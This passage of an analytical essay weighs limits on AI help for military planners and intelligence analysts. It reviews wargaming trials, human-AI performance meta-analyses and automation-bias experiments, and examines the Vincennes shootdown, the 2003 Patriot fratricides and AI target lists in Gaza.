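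Donovan was running GPT-4o, which was already over a year old. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) reported that in early 2026 War College faculty gave four commercial models the oral examination that the college's students take at the end of their course, and all four passed. The models' performance got worse under long questioning, according to the college's publication War Room. Some of the 2025 limits are therefore probably out of date, but passing an examination doesn't establish that officers plan better when they use a model.

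Careful preparation can also work around some of these weaknesses. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College played a Pacific campaign using a language model that instructors had given a map grid, doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while parallel teams without AI completed one or two. The officers using the model also identified 40 percent more risks and alternative developments, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). On the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed.

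The officers corrected the model repeatedly, for example by raising enemy lethality when it underestimated missile salvos. Supporters of maximising can fairly cite this exercise as one where AI gave people more occasions to use their judgment, though supporters of caps can reply that these officers knew enough to see that the losses were too low. The exercise is limited evidence for either side, because the authors were instructors and students at the college and several had taken part. A team that plays more turns will also come across more risks. The authors also claim that hundreds of simulated runs within each turn made nine turns equal to 900 conventional ones, but those runs repeat the model's assumptions, including any wrong ones, whereas each conventional turn makes officers think again.

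### Trials with analysts and forecasters

The closest test of intelligence analysis comes from the German armed forces' university in Munich. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to work with or without an AI tool that could search and summarise text and pick out names, places and dates. Everyone received the same 50 news articles, collected around the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were distractions that contained the same keywords.

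Participants answered a commander's questions, citing a source for each answer, and then estimated the probability of various statements. Under time pressure, the group with AI gave better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. It was no more confident in its sources than the group without AI. This is good evidence for using AI in the early stages of analysis, since the tool found and condensed material and left the assessment to the analyst. A cap that allowed AI to gather and sort material but not to draw conclusions would keep much of that benefit. However, the study is small, and Nitzl and colleagues warn that AI is of limited use with ambiguous and contradictory information, which is where analysts' judgment matters most.

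In a Brazilian pilot study, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four air force image analysts and an AI system the same ten-question test on radar and antenna doctrine. Both scored eight out of ten, but the system took 7.1 minutes and the analysts took 26.5 on average. The planned trial in which analysts use the system has not yet taken place, so the study does not yet show whether AI help improves their decisions.

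Forecasting experiments have the advantage that answers can eventually be checked against events. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested 991 people on six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model set up to give expert advice, and others a model designed to be overconfident and tend to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy by between 24 and 28 percent over the control group. When one question that distorted the results was excluded, the improvement was 41 percent with the expert model and 29 percent with the overconfident one.

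Surprisingly, a deliberately bad adviser helped a lot, perhaps because even a flawed frontier model supplied knowledge that most participants lacked, or because arguing with it made them think harder. But the participants were not intelligence professionals, who have less to gain from basic advice.

Financial analysts, like intelligence analysts, read a great deal and forecast for a living. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate in reports they prepared with an AI tool from the data company FactSet. Forecasts from a machine-learning model using essentially the same information did not get worse, which suggests that the analysts had the information they needed but used it less well. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the reports might have contributed to the decline.

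Analysts also check other people's reasoning. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared how well the three kinds of team checked whether published social science results could be reproduced. People assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people alone.

### When a pair beats its better member

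With results this mixed, the average over many experiments is more informative than any one of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

They asked whether a person working with AI did better than the person alone, and whether the pair did better than whichever of the two was better alone. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the pair did better.

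On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite results. The pair beat both the people and the AI working alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's own 73 percent.

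The hotel reviews help explain why. If the person and the AI err independently, out of 100 reviews both are right on about 40 and both are wrong on about 12. They disagree on the other 48, and the AI is right on 33 of those. Someone who always defers to the AI gets 73 right, so to do better, a person has to pick the right side in more than 33 of the disagreements. The actual score of 69 implies that people picked the right side in about 29. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are weak at the task are also weak at telling when the AI is wrong.

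This finding supports part of the argument for caps. People add most to a machine's work when they are good at the task, so losing that skill would also reduce the value of the pair. But the finding equally supports the conclusion that where software is clearly better and accuracy is all that matters, the best policy may be to let it do the task alone, since restricting it would only make the results worse.

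Results also varied by task. Choosing among fixed options produced losses (g = −0.27), while creating open-ended work such as a text or an image produced a gain (g = 0.19) too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Drafting courses of action looks like a creation task, but choosing one of three is a decision. So the 2024 results don't settle whether Nguyen's crew would have improved on software that was right 97 percent of the time.

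Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, which comprise 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the agreement with their 2024 review makes a large error less likely.

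The 0.53 is a rough guide to the benefit lost on tasks covered by a cap. It averages gains in both speed and accuracy across very different kinds of work, so an intelligence unit might lose much more or much less. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that their estimates don't establish how AI help affects learning or skill over time.

People may also do badly with AI in experiments because they rarely get the chance to learn how it behaves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. When participants received both the AI's explanations and the right answers, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included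 zero). When participants received only the explanations, the combination clearly did worse (g = −0.31). No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain these results.

If the pattern holds, it is a problem for strategic intelligence, where an analyst may wait years to learn whether an estimate was right. Imagery analysts can get feedback sooner, because a unit can give them old pictures whose contents it has since confirmed.

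The benefit of AI help also varies widely between people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot on the betting market Polymarket. Most people either deferred to the model and so matched it, or used it to confirm a guess they had already made and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with it and equalled or beat the market. Ming's result suggests that one rule for every analyst would help some and hold back others.

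The software keeps improving. By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. On questions of this kind, the average analyst who adjusts an AI system's forecast is now likely to make it worse.

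### Speed, options, validity and the final decision

A staff can produce plans faster, and produce more of them, without its commander making better decisions. A plan is valid if the force could carry it out, with weapons that suit the targets and enough fuel to get home. The quality of the decision depends on how well the commander chose given what anyone could have known, including which aims to put first and which risks to run. For example, software might offer 300 valid ways to destroy a bridge, but using any of them would be a bad decision if the army was known to need the bridge the following week.

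In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes this gap from his experience as a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used language models in real campaign planning. The models repeatedly produced tidy accounts of the command's purpose, but each one failed somewhere, usually because it favoured one of the command's roles over another. Denzel worries that a plan can be coherent and easy to defend when nobody has decided what matters most, but he doesn't want less AI. His team compared where the competing drafts failed and advised the commander to accept three distinct roles instead of forcing them into one.

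All three DASH trials of 2025 measured speed and the number of solutions. They also measured validity or error, mainly for the software's own output. Another sprint, in September 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected workload data, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported no accuracy figures. At the staff college, instructors counted turns and risks, and senior observers judged the finished plans favourably. The German experiment compared analysts' answers with experts' views, and the forecasting studies compared predictions with real events, but no commander acted on those answers or predictions.

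None of these trials measured whether commanders made better final decisions when their staffs had AI. A war game could test this if matched staffs planned with and without AI, commanders chose from their plans, and umpires who didn't know which staffs had AI played out each choice against a live opponent. It would take many games, because the better decision doesn't always win. The War College team that trusted Donovan's plan nearly lost, but that was a single game.

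## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine, or reject right advice?

Experiments can measure how often people, like the War College team, trust wrong advice, because the experimenter decides whether the machine's advice is right and sees whether people follow it. Published rates of following wrong advice range from under 4 percent to about 80 percent, partly because researchers count it differently.

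### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five untimed practice rounds, learning after each whether they were right. Then they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds per aircraft and some features obscured.

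After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They read either that the teammate had gone through "extensive testing and training" or that its testing was still under way. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn scored this by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent and those with the highest 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it. They think beginners distrust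 AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot strike a balance.

The results support this account only in part. A changed answer could be a correction or a mistake, so the 25 percent is not a rate of automation bias. The people who knew most about AI changed their answers least, but if they were striking a balance, they should have fallen between the other two groups. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of about 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI right.

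An appendix has better evidence because it separates helpful changes from harmful ones. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were helpful rose from about half for people with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

Skill at the task also mattered. When the advice came from an AI, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with a perfect practice score. Supporters of caps would expect skilled people to defer less, but deferring less helps only when the advice is wrong.

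### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Both groups did the same ten timed rounds, with the same AI or human advisers and the same descriptions of how well tested each adviser was.

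The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

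The last row is the most informative about automation bias, because only wrong advice can mislead people. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The adjusted rates also account for differences in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

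Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs about as often for both (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The paper's descriptive tables give higher overall switching rates, but they also show cadets switching less than civilians.

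Trusting a tested system more is sensible and is part of calibrated reliance. It did not help the cadets in this experiment, because Kahn and colleagues made the "extensively tested" adviser wrong as often as the other one. How safely an officer can rely on such a label depends on how good the testing was.

### Did both groups reject almost half of all good advice?

The measure behind the 44 to 45 percent figure for algorithm aversion probably counts many people who rejected nothing. The figure is therefore probably weaker evidence than it looks that people already waste a great deal of good advice, which would be an argument against caps.

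Kahn and colleagues recorded aversion whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch to it, but a participant whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals are too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI and the cadet agreed. The paper's total is 516, so it appears to include rounds in which they agreed.

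By a rough calculation, about 258 of the 516 rounds would have had right advice. Cadets switched to it in about 29 of these and kept their own answer in about 229. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, right advice would have contradicted them only about 59 times, and they would have rejected it about 30 of those times. In the other 199 cases counted as "aversion", cadets would have rightly kept a right answer.

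On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the good corrections they received. That is still a lot, but the estimate depends on practice scores from untimed rounds. The near-identical rates for cadets and civilians only weakly support the paper's conclusion that cadets were no less averse to algorithms. Right advice came in only about half the rounds, so the measure could not go much above 50 percent, and both groups came close to that limit because they seldom changed their answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

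*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. To test this, researchers need to break down results by first answer, advice and final answer together.

### What explains the cadets' advantage?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, but accept that they can't prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, and the cadets outscored the civilians on every measure of AI background. But in the statistical analysis, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while AI background did not. The difference could come from military training, from how the academy selects applicants, or from cadets putting more effort into a survey for their own course director than members of the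 public put into one for a pollster.

The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 percent right, when guessing would give 50. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The adjusted rates account for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The two groups are also harder to compare because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it in 2025. The researchers reply that recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and that the average person still knows little about it. But the main finding of the earlier experiment was that people respond differently to AI advice as they become more familiar with AI, so civilians in 2025 might have followed wrong advice more or less often than those in 2022.

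The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias. Every adviser gave an answer, so the experiment couldn't show how often people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Missing such problems may be the more serious danger for an imagery analyst, as with the 520 unflagged pictures in the invented shift.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong. But correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would have lost that benefit.

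Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for working analysts. Those in this study were in their early to mid-twenties and only had to compare three features with a guide. An analyst judging whether an informant is lying has no guide to check against. Experience might make her harder to mislead, or years with a reliable system might have made her less watchful. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.

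### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, report much higher rates in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the result.

Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

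In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 121 could not. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

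People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Those with access also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 percent figure covers only puzzles on which people chose to ask for help. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot would have been wrong, participants asked it and followed its answer about 42 percent of the time, more than double the civilians' 18 percent in the aircraft task. One possible reason is that the aircraft task made people answer before they saw any advice, while the puzzle solvers could ask first. If so, that would favour a cap that requires analysts to answer before they see the AI's advice, but the two experiments also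 differ in the task, the adviser and the explanations it gave.

Supporters of maximising can also use these results. With the chatbot wrong half the time, people with access averaged about 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for those without it. If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, access would break even when 71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) = 45.8, where r is the share of its answers that are right. Solving for r shows that a chatbot that was right only 36 percent of the time would do these people no harm on average.

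The threshold is so low because the participants did badly without help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a range of 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which automated aids may do more harm than good. The figure could be higher still for a highly skilled analyst.

Following a wrong answer also doesn't reduce accuracy if the person would have got the question wrong anyway. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, of which the AI had got 76 wrong. On those 76, participants who saw the model's top two answers adopted wrong ones more often than not, yet they scored no worse than people who had seen nothing from the model. In such cases the force still loses an independent check on the questions where it most needs one.

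In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving about half of 485 people a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The hurried group followed wrong answers about as often as the others (72.3 percent against 74.6). They followed right answers less often (67.4 percent against 80.3), though the time limit's effects on the two rates did not differ by a statistically reliable amount.

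Time pressure made everyone less accurate. On a puzzle without the chatbot, people under the time limit were right 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for the rest. Under the limit, regular users of the chatbot were right 71.3 percent of the time when its advice was right and 12.1 percent when its advice was wrong. Some of the lost accuracy came from people who ran out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Good advice would help a headquarters most in a crisis, when its staff would also have the least time to catch errors.

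Intelligence analysts must also be able to admit when the evidence does not support an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this willingness with questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. Without AI, people admitted ignorance 44 percent of the time and answered correctly 27 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. With AI advice, they admitted ignorance 3 percent of the time and answered correctly 9 percent of the time. Paying them for accuracy raised these figures only to 8 and 16 percent. The study did not test whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

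### The trouble with reliable machines

The machines in these experiments were wrong about half the time or more. Armed forces would reject software that errs so often, so analysts will mostly use systems that are usually right, and these may be harder to supervise.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues' account of the review, participants made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. Each time people check an aid and find nothing wrong, they have less reason to check it again. Psychologists call the resulting lack of vigilance complacency.

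*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though never as many as when they did the work by hand. Both experts and beginners become complacent. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they are doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift, which are ordinary conditions in an operations centre.

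Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people doing a single task, though specialists had generally thought it occurred only when people were juggling several. The task was typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, and much intelligence analysis is similar. But they describe a fragmented literature in which few studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports a small experiment at France's aerospace laboratory in which 16 participants' minds wandered no more with a reliable system than with an unreliable one, which suggests that reliable systems may not cause bias by letting attention drift.

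Accurate software can still be the better choice if it makes its users complacent. In an invented example, one program mislabels 10 of every 100 vehicles and its user catches half of the errors, so five get through. A more accurate program mislabels only one, and even if its complacent user misses it, one error gets through instead of five.

Complacency becomes dangerous when conditions change. If an enemy finds camouflage that makes the better program mislabel 20 vehicles in 100, its user may miss all 20 errors, while someone in the habit of checking might catch ten. Complacency is therefore a stronger reason for a cap when a capable enemy is trying to deceive the software than in routine peacetime work.

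### Good advice that people turn down

Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane.

Some researchers think people reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI answered questions together, found that people missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and that it misled them on 1.7 percent. It also cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was more common than over-reliance across many human-AI systems. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses one explanation, that people expect a machine to be perfect and so lose too much faith in it after an error.

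Sometimes a force is better off if people do not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), by Lauren Kahn, who worked on both aircraft experiments, gives the example of F/A-18 jets launching from American carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle more reliably than even elite pilots and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Requiring pilots to practise manual control during live launches would be reckless.

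If analysts already ignore much of the good advice they get, a cap by task or by time would leave them with even less of it. A cap by order needn't have this effect. Comparing their own answers with the software's could even reduce analysts' algorithm aversion, if they learn which answers were right.

### Can training do the work of a cap?

The West Point result gives supporters of maximising some reason to hope that a force can reduce automation bias without limiting AI. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to do so because they control their own training, testing and procedures.

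Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, provides the strongest evidence that people can get better at telling good advice from bad without restrictions on their access. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2 percent against 87.6). They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it does not establish how much either would achieve alone.

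Practice with faulty software may also help. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, cites research in which people who saw a system make errors during training later checked it more and showed less automation bias. An instructor could plant such errors in an exercise without taking the tool away from anyone on duty.

Teaching people about AI may not be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. AI-Rx, a newsletter on health care, describes a trial in which doctors with AI literacy training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3 percent accuracy, while those with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9 percent. Some of that gap is the benefit of good advice that the first group never received, and because both groups had AI, the trial does not establish that the doctors would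 have done better alone. But their training did not fully protect them from the errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that efforts to make clinicians verify what software tells them have had little success so far.

Training analysts to do the task itself differs from teaching them about AI. People who were good at recognising aircraft changed their answers less often on a machine's advice, and they had practised without any advice. Giving recruits the same kind of practice would mean withholding AI from them for a while, as a cap by career stage does.

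## What happened when forces relied on decision aids in war?

People in these experiments usually had one adviser and one question to answer. Crews and targeting staffs in combat have several displays, colleagues shouting reports and sometimes less than a minute to decide. Official investigators have published at least part of their findings on two older cases, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and the Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Both involved missile crews rather than intelligence analysts. The public record on AI targeting in Gaza and Iran is closer to analysts' work but much thinner, and depends heavily on anonymous officials.

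### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track aircraft by radar and guide missiles to them, but it could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied the plane's height, speed, course and transponder signals, and the crew had to work out what the plane was, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). This contradicts Kahn and colleagues' description of the crew as rejecting the system's correct identification of the plane.

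Those data were right. The ship's tapes recorded the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside its assigned air corridor. But an operator announced it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, because he had picked up a military transponder code on a separate device. He had left that device pointed at the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military and civilian aircraft shared, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there.

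Shortly before the ship fired, a second crewman began reporting that the plane was descending towards them, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him. He later explained that he had reacted to people he knew were reliable.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and for most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and the plane did not answer the ship's radio warnings. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The investigators judged the ship's crew adequately trained, but found the officer coordinating air defence inexperienced. General George Crist, the head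 of US Central Command, thought the officer's inexperience had deprived Rogers of a second check on the reports reaching him.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used only the system's data. This is the best evidence that the crew relied on the machine too little. But Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one was heading for the ship. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every display correctly might have fired anyway.

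In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on the system's designers. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier systems at sea in the Vietnam War, had pushed for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in combat had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time.

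Ding also cites a reconstruction in which Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy plane coming in to land. A crewman who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Ding treats this as possible rather than proven. If it happened, at least one of the false reports came from someone who did consult Aegis.

Requiring the adviser to check an alarming report against his own screen might have saved the airliner, and so might the indicator that Jaffe wanted. Crowe recommended both kinds of change after the shootdown, and either would have made the crew use the system more. A cap on machine help would not have saved the airliner, and could only have removed the best evidence that it was climbing.

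### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two coalition planes. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battery fired at it, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

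In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, which is about level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. There is a strong case for automatic mode against incoming ballistic missiles, because interception is too fast and complicated for people to direct. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no missile caused damage or loss of life.

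The board also found that the way crews operated Patriot did not suit this war. The procedure was largely automatic, and instructors had taught operators to trust the software, as they might have to under a heavy missile attack. But only nine enemy missiles arrived in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification transponder had failed.

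The British inquiry, which Ding quotes, said the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for taking account of soldiers when it designs equipment.) A skilled crew could have used a minute to consider whether the object was flying like a missile, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the software's label.

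John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army put less experienced people in Patriot crews and gave them less training. An Army board of inquiry criticised the remaining training as "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing soon after the invasion acknowledged that some skills had "atrophied". The officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become worse at tracking everything else in the sky.

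This is a rare official admission that operators of an automated system had lost skills they needed. But the briefing attributes the loss to what the officers practised. Officers using a manual system might have lost the same skills if they had trained only against missiles.

The Army had started with something close to a cap. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly, according to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*. This restriction was partly ordinary quality control. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode, although Hawley warned against it in a 1992 paper. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

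After the Tornado was destroyed, commanders tried another limit. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. When the false missile appeared on 2 April, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was available. The standby limit worked only if the people lifting it understood that the software could then fire without a further order.

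The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. They fired no more shots in that campaign, so they hit no more friendly planes. Hawley adds that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came, because approval could have taken longer than the missiles' flight time allowed.

A different cap might have saved the two planes, but it would be hard to design. Letting the software engage missiles automatically and leaving aircraft to people would have failed here, because the software had classified the Tornado as one kind of missile and reported another where the F/A-18 was flying. Crews would have had to check the classification of every track, which would have slowed their response to real missiles, and they would have needed the skill to do it. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software and a new command post intended to give people more control,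 Hawley and his colleagues found that similar mistakes were "all-too-frequent" and that the crews' training had again fallen short.

### Target lists in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli army used several data systems to propose targets in Gaza. The best known are Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Arab News reported that the army's analysts found about 50 targets a year before such systems and as many as 100 a day with them. The comparison exaggerates the software's effect because it is between an ordinary year and the busiest days of a war, when the army would have put more people on the work even without the software.

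The most serious claims come from the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. As Kane and Chaudhry (2026) summarise them in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people, officers estimated that 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If that error rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

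The army disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to check either version against the army's records.

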